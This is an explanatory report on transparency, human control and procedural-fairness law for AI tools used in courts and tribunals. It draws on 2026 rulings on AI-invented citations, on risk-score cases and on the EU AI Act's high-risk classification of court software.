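# Transparency and Human Control of AI in Legal Decision-Making: What the Requirements Mean and How to Test Them

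## What AI does in legal decisions, and what transparency and control mean

Courts, tribunals and public authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare, and sometimes to draft, decisions in legal disputes. The software ranges from speech recognition, which transcribes hearings, to language models, which generate text and can draft a judgment from a case file. The decision-maker is the judge, tribunal member, arbitrator or official with the legal authority to decide the case.

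Rules for these systems commonly require them to be transparent and to stay under human control. Both terms have more than one meaning. A court can honestly call its system transparent because it has put a notice on its website, but a litigant cannot learn from that notice why the draft in her case does not account for a receipt. An auditor has to decide which meaning applies before testing anything.

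AI is already common in courts. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, keeps a public register of court technology. Its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 176 tools in the register, 51 of them added in 2025. In the United States, Northwestern University researchers surveyed 112 federal judges. More than 60 percent had used an AI tool in their judicial work at least once, and about 22 percent used one daily or weekly (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026).

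### The roles AI can take

The legal scholar Tania Sourdin distinguishes "Judge AI", which replaces the judge, from "supportive Judge AI", which assists the judge. Bennett Moses prefers a scale of roughly seven steps, along which human involvement in the decision and its reasons gradually falls.

| Role | What the system produces | What remains for the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription and search | A transcript, or a list of documents that match a query | Nearly everything, provided the transcript is right and the list complete |
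| Summarising a file | A short account of the claim, the defence and the evidence | Finding the facts, from the summary or from the file itself |
| Selecting and applying law | Statutes and cases that seem to govern, and how they fit the facts | Checking those authorities and looking for missing ones |
| Scoring a person's risk | A number or band, such as the chance of missing a hearing | Deciding how much weight the number deserves |
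| Drafting reasons | The text of a judgment | Testing whether the reasons hold and support the result |
| Proposing an outcome | A result, such as an award of a stated sum | Agreeing or disagreeing |
| Deciding subject to sign-off | A finished decision that takes effect on approval | Approving or blocking it |

Courts differ in how much of a judge's work they let AI assist with. HMCTS, which runs the courts in England and Wales, is exploring AI for transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation, which it presents as support for staff and judges (HMCTS, 2026). In Los Angeles, six judges and their research attorneys have a tool called Learned Hand that summarises motions and helps draft tentative rulings, according to *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (Mihalovich and Johnson). Chinese courts have gone further in some settings, with software that finds similar cases and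 generates draft judgments (Ferrari, 2026). Quebec's courts allow much less. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) summarises guidelines under which judges there may use generative AI to correct or translate text they have already written, but not to analyse facts, assess evidence or draft reasons.

A tool's label is a poor guide to which step of a decision it handles. CEPEJ filed 33 of the 51 new tools under "decision support", a category that includes both text summaries and the calculation of sentencing scales. CEPEJ had no reports of fully automated decisions "without any human supervision", but that doesn't show how much supervision other decisions made with AI receive.

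People also disagree about which uses courts should adopt first. The judiciary of England and Wales began its pilots with uses it considers lower-risk, including summaries. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) place structured summaries of procedural documents in the third and last phase of adoption, after help with routine orders, and recommend that judges verify them thoroughly. CEPEJ's order is better because summarising, though it looks clerical, can affect the decision. A judge who relies on a summary that omits a defence will decide the case without considering that defence.

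### How a risk score and a language model produce an output

A statistical risk score starts from records of past people and what happened to them. Suppose a court wants to estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing. Analysts take several thousand old cases, note a few facts about each defendant, and choose a weight for each fact so that the resulting estimates match the old outcomes as closely as possible. In logistic regression, a common method, the formula adds the weighted facts into a total, z, and converts it into a probability:

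p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With invented weights, the total z might start at −2.0, rise by 0.7 for each hearing missed before, and rise by 0.4 if another charge is pending. A defendant with two missed hearings and a pending charge then has z = −2.0 + 1.4 + 0.4 = −0.2, which gives a probability of about 45%. Without the pending charge, z is −0.6 and the probability is about 35%. If the court labels everyone above 40% "high risk", the pending charge moves this defendant into that band.

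The 45% describes a group: if the formula fits well, roughly 45% of past defendants with the same entries missed a hearing. A hospital stay on the day of an earlier hearing can't change the number because the formula has no input for it. People chose the 40% line, and the data don't determine where it should be. Some products use more complicated formulas and some suppliers keep the weights secret, but anyone who has the formula can rerun it and see what each fact contributed.

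A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), calculates a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the end, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which developers set through training. They first run the model on a vast body of text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions, then train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers.

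This is why a language model can invent authorities. Legal citations follow a very regular format of two names, a year, a court and a number. Training text contains so many of them that the model can produce a plausible citation whether or not the case exists, and the basic procedure includes no step for checking. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two causes. The first is that when a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, statistical pressure in training leads it to produce some false ones. The second is that the usual tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting it doesn't know. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would score better on average only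 when the chance of being right was above 50%.

Judges as well as lawyers have cited cases that do not exist. Lee recounts one such judgment from Quebec, which the newspaper *La Presse* exposed in March 2026. CEPEJ recommends automatic checks of citations against official legal sources, which should catch most invented cases. These checks do not catch the other kind of error in CEPEJ's definition of hallucination, in which the output contradicts the source text. For example, a summary might cite every case correctly but say that the defendant admits a debt that the defence denies.

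Unlike the simple formula, a language model can also generate reasons for its draft that may not match what determined the result, because it produces them token by token, like the rest of its text. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that changed the output, and fluent wording is not evidence that it does.

### A drafting assistant for small claims

An invented court handles 12,000 small money claims a year, such as unpaid invoices, withheld deposits and faulty goods. All the evidence is in documents. Ten judges each sign about 1,200 decisions a year, or six a day over 200 working days. A company (the provider) supplies a language model, which the court (the deployer) uses as a drafting assistant. For each claim, the assistant reads the file, summarises the facts, selects the law and drafts a decision with reasons and an amount. A judge edits the draft and signs it. The court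 keeps a decision record for every claim: the inputs, the model version, the output, the judge's edits and the final decision.

The drafting assistant therefore fills every role in the table from summary to proposed outcome except risk scoring. CEPEJ would put it in the most advanced stage of adoption, which covers draft decisions in highly standardised procedures. It suggests piloting such tools in, for example, small claims where all the evidence is documentary.

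Suppose a builder sues for €1,800 for a new bathroom. The customer answers that the builder never tiled one wall, and attaches a photograph. The summary mentions her answer but omits the photograph, and the draft awards the builder the full €1,800.

### Three things called transparency

Disclosure of use means telling the parties that AI played a part in their case, and what part. One British judge disclosed in a few lines that he had used AI mainly to summarise the documents, had satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate, and had not used it for legal research (quoted in Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*). CEPEJ's guidelines give parties a right to know which elements of a decision AI assisted. Mihalovich and Johnson found that the Los Angeles and Riverside county courts in California require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document.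 Under that rule, the court in the example could arguably disclose nothing in any of its 12,000 cases, since a judge edits every draft.

System transparency is information about how a system was built, what data it uses, how well it works and where it fails. The maker of Learned Hand says it tests the tool for accuracy and bias, but it had not published the results when Mihalovich and Johnson wrote. A party could know that the tool was used on her motion without knowing how often it gets motions wrong.

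An explanation is an account of why the system produced a particular output in a particular case. (AI legislation has its own definitions of explainability.) An explanation differs from the reasons in a judgment, which justify the result in law. In the bathroom claim, the draft may set out contract law correctly, but the explanation for the full award is that the summary omitted the photograph.

Different people need different amounts of these things. The customer needs disclosure first, because without it she has no reason to ask whether a program dropped her photograph. She then needs an explanation of the draft in her own case, and an accuracy rate across 12,000 claims is of little use to her. The judge needs to know where the system tends to fail, and needs each statement in the draft to point to a page in the file so that checking takes minutes. An appeal court reviews the judge's reasons.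 If the customer complains that the judge never considered her evidence, the court also needs the decision record to see what the draft contained and what the judge changed. An auditor needs all three, with far more detail about the system than any public notice provides.

The useful facts for the public are which courts use AI, for which tasks and with what measured results. Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, argues that courts must be open about their use of AI, but also that people will accept an adverse decision less readily if it seems to come from a machine (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). If he is right about the second point, courts will have some temptation to disclose as little as the rules allow.

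### Control as five separate powers

Controllability means that authorised people can limit, correct, refuse, stop and replace a system, and that these actions have the effect they intend. Different people often hold these powers, and a court can have some without the others.

Limiting a system means deciding which tasks it may do. The Superior Court of Quebec did this in a 98-day pilot that ended in March 2026. Its 22 volunteer judges could use AI assistants to revise or translate a text, find a statutory provision or correct a citation, but the court did not authorise the tools to draft judgments or interpret the law (Superior Court of Quebec, *AI Pilot Project Summary of Results*). The limit in Los Angeles is less binding. The contract there already allows use on criminal motions to suppress evidence, but the court's leaders have so far chosen to keep the tool in the civil division.

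Correction applies to both the individual decision and the system that drafts it. The judge in the bathroom claim can put the photograph back and reduce the award. But someone also has to change the system so that it stops omitting photographs, and often only the provider can do that. Until then, the judge can correct each decision but can't prevent the same omission in the next draft.

Refusal means setting the output aside. A judge quoted by Rozenberg in *Judging AI* says, "What I choose to do with the proposals is up to me." CEPEJ's guidelines protect this freedom by letting judges opt out of AI suggestions and depart from them without having to justify it. If judges had to write a memo to reject a draft but could accept it with a click, the extra work would discourage them from rejecting it.

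The power to stop the system applies to every case at once. If an update makes the drafting assistant miscalculate interest, somebody must have the authority to switch it off that day and must know what happens to the drafts already waiting in ten judges' queues. This power depends on a fallback procedure for continuing the work while the system is off. CEPEJ wants courts to keep the capacity to return to their previous systems and to change providers without losing functions. Suppose a claim takes a judge 30 minutes with the drafting assistant and 90 without it. Switching it off for a year adds 12,000 hours of work, enough for about eight full-time people. A court that no longer has those people cannot stop the system in practice, even if it has the authority to do so.

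Human oversight is the set of arrangements by which people watch a system and step in when it errs. It depends on people having the power to intervene and on someone noticing when there is reason to.

### Two meanings of "fully controllable"

A provider who calls a system fully controllable may mean that authorised people hold all five powers, but a litigant will more likely take the phrase to mean that the judge's own judgment settles the result. The judiciary of England and Wales asks for both. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued in October 2026, commits the judiciary to AI that supports judicial decision-making without replacing it. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve any AI-generated material, and that AI may not determine outcomes or displace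 the judge's reasoning. A signature can document the judge's approval, but it is much weaker evidence that the reasoning was the judge's own.

The failure here is delegation. The decision-maker adopts the system's output in place of their own judgment, and so no longer decides. Courts have their own case law on when this makes a decision unlawful. Delegation can happen even when the decision-maker has the power to intervene and acts in good faith. The judge in the bathroom claim opens the draft and finds a clear summary, the right statute and a sum that adds up. Nothing on the page gives her a reason to open the attachments. She could correct the draft, refuse it or report the fault, but she signs it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led them to question it. One Los Angeles judge told Mihalovich and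 Johnson of a related worry, that courts will take the tool's analysis as a reference point "and then get stuck to that initial analysis".

Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026) concerns a ruling that judicial immunity covers a judge accused of relying wholly on AI in an order. Whether or not the accusation is true, a judge who signs an order has the authority to write a different one, so the complaint is about whether the judge exercised any judgment.

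Counting how often judges disagree with the system is not enough to show whether they are deciding cases or delegating them. Suppose the ten judges change the outcome in 60 of the 12,000 drafts. If only those 60 drafts were wrong, the judges caught every error, but if 600 were wrong, they signed at least 540 wrong decisions. Agreement is not in itself a sign of delegation either, because a judge who reads the file, forms a view and then finds that the draft matches it has decided the case.

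Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that judges signed drafts by human clerks long before AI. The Los Angeles court says it evaluates Learned Hand against the expectations it has of law clerks and research attorneys. The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't excuse signing AI drafts unread, because a judge who signs a clerk's draft unread has also delegated the decision. The scale also differs, since ten clerks have different blind spots, while a single model drafts all 12,000 decisions. If the model tends to leave out photographs, it can do so in cases before every judge in the court.

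Transparency doesn't guarantee control in either sense. A court could publish the whole formula for the missed-hearing score, tell each defendant their result and show how each fact changed it, so that anyone with a calculator could check the number. But if a local rule required detention for everyone above 40%, with no exceptions, a defendant at 45% would know exactly why she was going to jail, and the judge would be unable to release her.

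Riverside County is nearly the reverse. Seven civil and probate attorneys there have access to Learned Hand, mainly for research memos, and the court's chief executive says it does not draft tentative rulings. Because the court has limited the task, and attorneys and a judge stand between a memo and a ruling, control looks reasonably good, at least on the five powers. But the court refused to tell Mihalovich and Johnson whether plaintiffs know about tests on their cases. Its policy also requires no disclosure for a memo that a person has partly written, so a party could lose a motion without ever learning that the tool had worked on it.

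## Which principles of fair procedure and administrative law apply

When a losing party complains that AI helped to write a decision, judges mostly turn to principles that long predate computers. These principles determine who must hear a case, who must decide it, and what the parties may learn about the reasons for the decision.

How directly these principles apply depends on who is deciding. Officials and tribunals get their powers from statutes, so administrative law binds them directly. A person who loses a benefit can ask a court to review whether the official followed a fair procedure and stayed within the statute. A party who loses before a judge normally appeals and relies on a fair-trial guarantee such as Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, section 34 of the South African Constitution or the due process clauses of the US Constitution. The rules against delegation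 and fettering were developed for officials and apply to judges mainly by analogy. Arbitrators get their power from the parties' contract, and a court can annul an award only on grounds that a statute lists.

Judicial independence bars a ministry from ordering judges to follow a drafting tool it supplies. But it also protects the secrecy of deliberation, so an auditor who could demand an official's working papers may have no right to see a judge's drafts.

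### What each principle demands of an AI tool

The right to be heard means that a party learns the case against them and can answer it before the decision. It exists partly to show respect and partly to improve accuracy, since people know things about their own case that others may miss. A tool that prepares the file must therefore pass each side's evidence to the decision-maker. The drafting assistant did not do this when it left out the customer's photograph. If the tool introduces a fact or legal argument that neither side raised, the decision-maker should let both sides answer it before relying on it.

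The principle that "he who decides must hear" is a stricter version of the same idea. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), traders at a livestock market complained that the agriculture secretary had fixed their rates without hearing or reading the evidence. The US Supreme Court accepted that subordinates may sift and analyse evidence, but held that the official who decides must consider and appraise it. This standard is workable for AI summaries. A judge may start from a summary but must also look at the evidence behind it.

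The duty to give reasons varies by jurisdiction. For example, English common law imposes no general duty on officials, though many statutes do. Reasons let the losing party understand and challenge the decision, and writing them tests whether the decision holds up. Justice Martin Sheehan relied on this second purpose in the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), where he annulled an arbitrator's award over invented authorities. He quoted an earlier remark by Quebec's Court of Appeal that people who judge often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to write reasons for it. A language model removes that test because it can support an award of €1,800 or €900 with equal fluency. The decision-maker therefore has to check the reasons in a model's draft against the file before adopting them.

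The rule against unauthorised delegation prevents someone who receives a power to decide from passing it on without permission, because the legislature, or the parties to an arbitration, chose that person. Sheehan also derived this rule from the secrecy of deliberation, which exists so that an award reflects only the arbitrator's opinion. Somebody must therefore be able to say, for each task the tool performs, whether the tool is assisting or deciding, and what law permits it. Some statutes, such as Australian social security law, let officials use computer programs to make decisions. Without such a statute, an automated output may not count as a decision. In *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer used a template to generate a letter that appeared to let a taxpayer off interest charges. A majority of Australia's Full Federal Court held that the letter was not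 a decision because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one, so the taxpayer could not rely on it.

An official who has discretion but follows a fixed rule makes an error called fettering. In *British Oxygen v. Board of Trade* (1970), the House of Lords held that an official may have a policy but must stay willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The 40% line in the missed-hearing example would be fettering if court managers had set it and officials with discretion over release had to follow it. If the legislature had written the line into a statute, officials would have no discretion to fetter, and a defendant would have to rely on constitutional rights.

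Fixed rules can also enter a system without anyone in authority adopting them. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), law professor Danielle Citron describes how programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. In effect, they made policy that no official had approved and the public had no chance to comment on. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of every threshold and standing instruction in the system, with the name of the person who approved each one.

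Sheehan counts rigidity among the risks of AI in general because programs follow fixed logic. This describes a risk formula well but a language model poorly, since the same model may produce different drafts for the same claim on two runs. With the drafting assistant, habit is more likely to fetter the judge's discretion. A judge who sees the same proposed result for every late-deposit claim may stop looking for exceptions.

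Impartiality requires that decision-makers have no stake in the result and would not appear biased to a fair-minded observer who knew the facts. An AI tool's impartiality depends partly on whether its outputs change with facts that should not matter, such as a party's name, and on who controls it. If an electricity company that files 2,000 of the 12,000 claims also owned part of the provider, its opponents would have good reason to object. The usual legal test applies to the person deciding, so it can miss a one-sided tool. An unbiased judge can still adopt draft after draft that favours landlords, which is a reason to test the tool as well as the judge.

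Finally, courts reviewing an official's decision generally look at the material the official had and the reasons the official gave at the time. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to uphold an agency's order on grounds that the agency had not relied on. The rule stops officials from inventing better reasons after someone sues. Officials who use an AI tool therefore need to keep the decision record, because they may not be able to reproduce an earlier output after the tool is updated. The record can show what a decision-maker received and signed, but it seldom shows what they thought, and in a later round of the *Morgan* litigation, in 1941, the Supreme Court said that courts should not probe the secretary's mental processes.

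### Three rulings from 2026 on invented authorities

In the ARIHQ case, a care provider, Centre de Santé Osman, claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority for beds it had made available. Its agreement required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days. The authority last refused payment in November 2021, and the notice came in August 2024. An arbitrator dismissed the claim as late. Osman and its trade association, ARIHQ, asked the court to annul the award.

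Sheehan had no power to annul the award for being wrong, but one ground open to him was that the arbitrator had not followed the applicable procedure. The parties had chosen their arbitrator from a list of ten names and were entitled to have that person decide, so delegating the decision was a breach. Under the test the Quebec Superior Court applied, a breach must be significant, not a formality that could not have affected anything. The court then weighs the nature of the breach, whether it undermined the integrity of the proceedings, and how far it affected the award.

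The only authorities in the arbitrator's own analysis were an article that nobody could find, three judgments whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases, and an arbitral award that did not exist. He had cited the award for a limit set by contract, but a real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day limit in the Labour Code. The health authority argued that the court needed expert evidence before it could find that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan answered that civil cases are decided on the balance of probabilities. He inferred that the arbitrator had delegated his authority, found that this had probably affected the outcome, and ordered the parties to choose another arbitrator.

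Invented citations are good evidence that nobody checked the authorities, but weaker evidence of who chose the result, since an arbitrator could decide to dismiss a late claim and only then ask a chatbot for supporting cases. The finding on impact is also open to doubt, because a careful arbitrator might have dismissed Osman's claim using a real Court of Appeal ruling that had upheld a 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract. Sheehan cited that ruling earlier in the same judgment to reject a separate challenge to the award.

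The judgment leaves room for some use of AI. Sheehan wrote that an award might survive if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a lesser point, and that a court hearing an appeal might uphold a correct decision despite the breach. The health authority had also cited Federal Court rulings that upheld immigration decisions made with a spreadsheet tool called Chinook. Sheehan distinguished them because the evidence there showed that an officer had decided. The title of Blake (2026), *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, gives stricter advice than the judgment. Wolters Kluwer's commentary, *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, is closer to the judgment. It says that AI drafting alone would not have justified annulment if the arbitrator had verified his authorities. The Quebec ground for annulment closely matches one in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards,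 so courts elsewhere may find the reasoning useful.

India's rule is much harsher. The Supreme Court of India decided *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* on 2 July 2026. A company tribunal had opened insolvency proceedings against a firm that had guaranteed a loan, and an appeal tribunal had upheld the order, repeating the first tribunal's list of six precedents. The Supreme Court checked all six and found that three citations did not exist, two were correct but came with invented paragraphs, and one had both a wrong citation and an invented paragraph. The bank swore that its lawyers had not supplied the precedents and that the tribunal had found them through its own research.

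The Supreme Court of India declared that a decision relying on such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the result. It set aside both orders and sent the case back, preferably for a decision within two weeks. It expressly left "the rightful use of AI" alone and gave no view on who should win. The same two judges had objected earlier that year to a trial court's reliance on non-existent judgments (LiveLaw, *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct*, 2026).

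This rule is easy to apply and gives every tribunal a strong reason to check its citations, but some of the burden falls on parties who did nothing wrong. The appeal tribunal had also relied on a real clause in the guarantee, under which a merger would not release the guarantor. Under Quebec's test, the court would have had to consider how much the invented cases mattered compared with that clause. The Indian rule doesn't require that comparison, so the bank has to start again.

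The High Court of South Africa's decision in *FJL v TGO* (2026) is often cited for more than it decided. A divorced father was challenging an order that kept his children at a private school while he appealed. Both sides agreed that the acting judge's judgment contained a series of citation errors, including a citation to a nonexistent case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*. Two of the three appeal judges thought the order was correct and declined to discuss AI. The third, Judge Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately. She called AI the most plausible explanation for the *Lubbe* citation but expressly made no finding that anyone had used it. She would have held that the father had lost his constitutional right to a fair hearing if she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker. Her remarks about that unproven situation are one judge's view and do not bind later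 courts.

Both sides in *FJL* accepted that the errors did not make the order void. Opperman therefore considered the application afresh on real law, and the court dismissed the appeal. She also referred the acting judge's conduct to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers. An appeal court can repair a badly researched decision by considering the merits afresh, but Sheehan could not review the merits of the award and had to choose between leaving it in place and annulling it.

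In *FJL* the father's lawyers found the errors by checking the citations themselves. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* points out that South African law has no provision for disclosing how a judge drafted a judgment, so the lawyers could not get stronger evidence. Better tools are harder to audit, because an automatic citation checker would have removed the visible signs of trouble in all three cases, while a judge could still have signed the drafts unread.

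### Secret and unexplained scores

Courts had earlier faced a related problem with secret scoring methods. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, rated him high on all three of its scales, and the trial judge cited this as one reason for refusing probation. The maker treated the weights as a trade secret, so Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of information that had helped send him to prison.

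The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected that argument. Loomis had seen the score and could dispute it, and he could verify the 21 listed questions and answers about his record. The court held that a score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community. The trial judge said he would have passed the same sentence without the score, and the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes the weight the court gave this statement. The court required written warnings instead of disclosure. Sentencing reports must tell judges, among other things, that the tool's weights are secret and that some studies raise questions about how the tool scores minority offenders.

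This gives defendants little protection. Loomis could correct a wrong number of arrests, but he couldn't find out whether the formula gave arrests too much weight. The warnings give a judge reason to doubt the score but no guidance on how far to discount it. Once a judge says the sentence would have been the same anyway, a defendant has little means of showing that the score decided it. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the US Supreme Court asked for the federal government's view of the case in March 2017 and declined to hear it that June.

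Houston's school district rated teachers with a statistical model designed to measure each teacher's effect on test scores, and it used low ratings as grounds for dismissal. The supplier kept the software secret from both the teachers and the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted that the district did not audit the scores and that the teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with far more access than any teacher had. Teachers facing dismissal have a right to enough detail to show any error. The judge let the teachers' procedural due process claim go forward but dismissed their other claims.

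The judge did not order the supplier to open its code. According to a passage quoted in *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017), the proper remedy for high-stakes decisions based on secret algorithms is "to overturn the policy". The supplier may keep its code secret, but the public body may have to stop using the score. There was no trial. The union's press release, reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), reports an October 2017 settlement under which the district will not dismiss teachers based on scores they cannot independently test or challenge.

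The two American rulings are easier to reconcile than they first appear. The Houston judge described *Loomis* as a case in which the score was not the determinative factor, whereas the evidence before him included dismissal letters that cited the scores. But a teacher is now better placed to challenge a secret calculation than a defendant facing prison, and that difference is hard to justify.

In European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects, and gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and said the lender made the decision. The EU Court of Justice held that producing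 the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would owe the applicant a proper explanation, because the lender wouldn't have the information and the agency would say it hadn't made the decision.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. Trade secrecy does not automatically defeat the right. A company that relies on it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then balances the interests.

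These rulings could matter for the drafting assistant, though neither involved a court's own software. If judges sign almost every draft, a litigant could argue that the judges draw strongly on the drafts and that a signature does not make the decision human. This argument is plausible but untested. The litigant would probably have to raise it on appeal, because the GDPR bars data-protection authorities from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity.

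### Weighing safeguards for the drafting assistant

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a US Supreme Court case about ending disability benefits, sets out a method for deciding how much procedure is enough. A court weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the present procedure together with the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. The decision binds American public bodies, but anyone can use the method.

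In the bathroom claim, the customer stands to lose €1,800. Because this is a dispute between private parties, the builder's interest in prompt payment counts too, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991). To estimate the risk of error, suppose summaries omit an important document in 3% of the 12,000 claims, or 360 a year, and judges notice half the omissions. If a third of the remaining 180 claims would have ended differently with the document included, 60 decisions a year are wrong. The table compares three safeguards, each used alone, with invented figures throughout.

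| Safeguard | Extra staff time a year | Wrong decisions prevented | Hours for each one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of attachments beside the draft, marking those the summary omits | 400 hours (2 minutes a claim) | 40 | 10 |
| Sending the summary to both parties for correction | 600 hours (3 minutes a claim) | 50 | 12 |
| Deciding every claim without the assistant | 12,000 hours (60 minutes a claim) | 60 at most | 200 or more |

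On these figures, the court should clearly adopt the list. Whether it should also send out the summaries depends on how many more wrong decisions they would prevent. If both safeguards together prevented 55 wrong decisions, the summaries would account for only 15 of them, and preventing each of those would take 40 hours. A court might reasonably decide that this is too much time for small debts but require the summaries for evictions.

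Citron warned that this kind of weighing goes wrong when a court looks at one claim at a time. A €30,000 expert examination of the software is far too expensive for a single claim of €1,800, but a fault in the software affects everyone, and the examination costs €2.50 per claim when spread across a year's claims. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw raised an older objection in 1976, that the *Mathews* test counts errors and costs but leaves out dignity. The table likewise omits one benefit of sending the customer the summary, which is that she can see somebody is listening.

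### Judges rationalise too, and they use clerks

Some lawyers will object that these requirements hold machines to a standard that judges don't meet. Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, admitted in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929) that he brooded over a case until a hunch came, and that the reasoned opinion followed. These lawyers will argue that if a judge's reasons may be a justification written after the decision, we shouldn't complain when a language model writes one.

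The objection is right that the law has never required a judgment to report the judge's psychology accurately. The law requires reasons that support the result and that the judge endorses. So the drafting assistant should not fail merely because a judge's published reasons differ from the causes of the draft. But the Quebec Court of Appeal's remark about first impressions is a good reply to the rest of the objection. A judge with a hunch may find that she can't write an opinion supporting it, and change her mind. If the assistant writes the opinion, she doesn't run into that difficulty.

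The Quebec Superior Court expressly allowed decision-makers to use research assistants and clerks, provided that responsibility for the drafting stays with the decision-maker. A clerk who drafts a judgment is bound by the court's duties of confidentiality, can withdraw over a conflict of interest, and can tell the judge without being asked that the evidence doesn't support the result. A judge can also ask the clerk why the photograph is missing and expect an answer based on what the clerk did, whereas a language model's answer may not reflect how it produced the draft. These differences justify checking AI drafts more closely, but they don't show that using them is delegation.

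Courts have also long accepted drafts from the winning side's lawyers, who are less neutral than either clerks or software. Relying on them is risky. Werksmans, a South African law firm, recounts *Shahid v. Esaam*, in which a trial judge in the US state of Georgia issued an order based on fake cases after the husband's lawyers cited two invented authorities in their papers. An appeal court had to intervene. Yet in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court criticised judges who copy a party's proposed findings word for word but held that such findings are still the court's own and stand unless clearly wrong. If even an interested party's draft can stand, a litigant in an American court will struggle to overturn a decision just because AI drafted it.

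In *Anderson*, though, the trial judge announced who had won before asking for a draft. The other side saw the draft and objected to it in detail, and the final findings departed from it in places. In the invented court, the draft comes before the decision, and the parties never see it.

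## Which AI rules cover a system, and how to turn them into testable requirements

AI rules put duties on the provider and the court before the system is first used, whereas the principles of fair procedure mostly apply after someone has lost a case. The most detailed AI rules are in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that places few duties on most software but many on systems it classes as high-risk. An auditor in the EU therefore starts by checking whether the system is high-risk.

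### How the AI Act classifies court software

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to facts. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that a system intended to help with either task is covered by point 8(a). The point also covers some dispute resolution outside court.

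The draft guidelines came out in May 2026 and are not binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission took comments until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. An auditor should check for the final version before relying on the draft.

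Courts and tribunals are judicial authorities, but bodies that administer courts and regulators that decide complaints are not. Software for a party's lawyer also falls outside point 8(a) of Annex III. A system that helps officials decide who gets a benefit comes under a different entry in that annex.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that Annex III would otherwise cover. A system qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares material for an assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, so an auditor should ask to see the reasoning. A system that profiles people, by using personal data to evaluate or predict something about them, cannot qualify. So if the missed-hearing score falls within Annex III, its provider can't exempt it as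 preparatory.

The table gives the Commission's view of common court tools.

| What the tool does | Class under the draft guidelines | What could change the class |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts judgments, including in small claims | High-risk | Limiting it to a different task |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case | High-risk | Searching only by keyword or area of law |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside point 8(a) | Summarising or selecting the key arguments |
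| Assigns cases by specialisation and workload | Outside point 8(a) | Assessing jurisdiction, or whether a panel should sit |
| Searches the evidence and builds a chronology | Outside point 8(a) | Evaluating the evidence or drawing conclusions |
| Searches and summarises published case law | Covered but exempt | Suggesting how the law applies to the case |
| Sorts new claims by type | Covered but exempt | Recommending whether a claim is admissible |
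| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists gaps | Covered but exempt | Suggesting how to fill the gaps |

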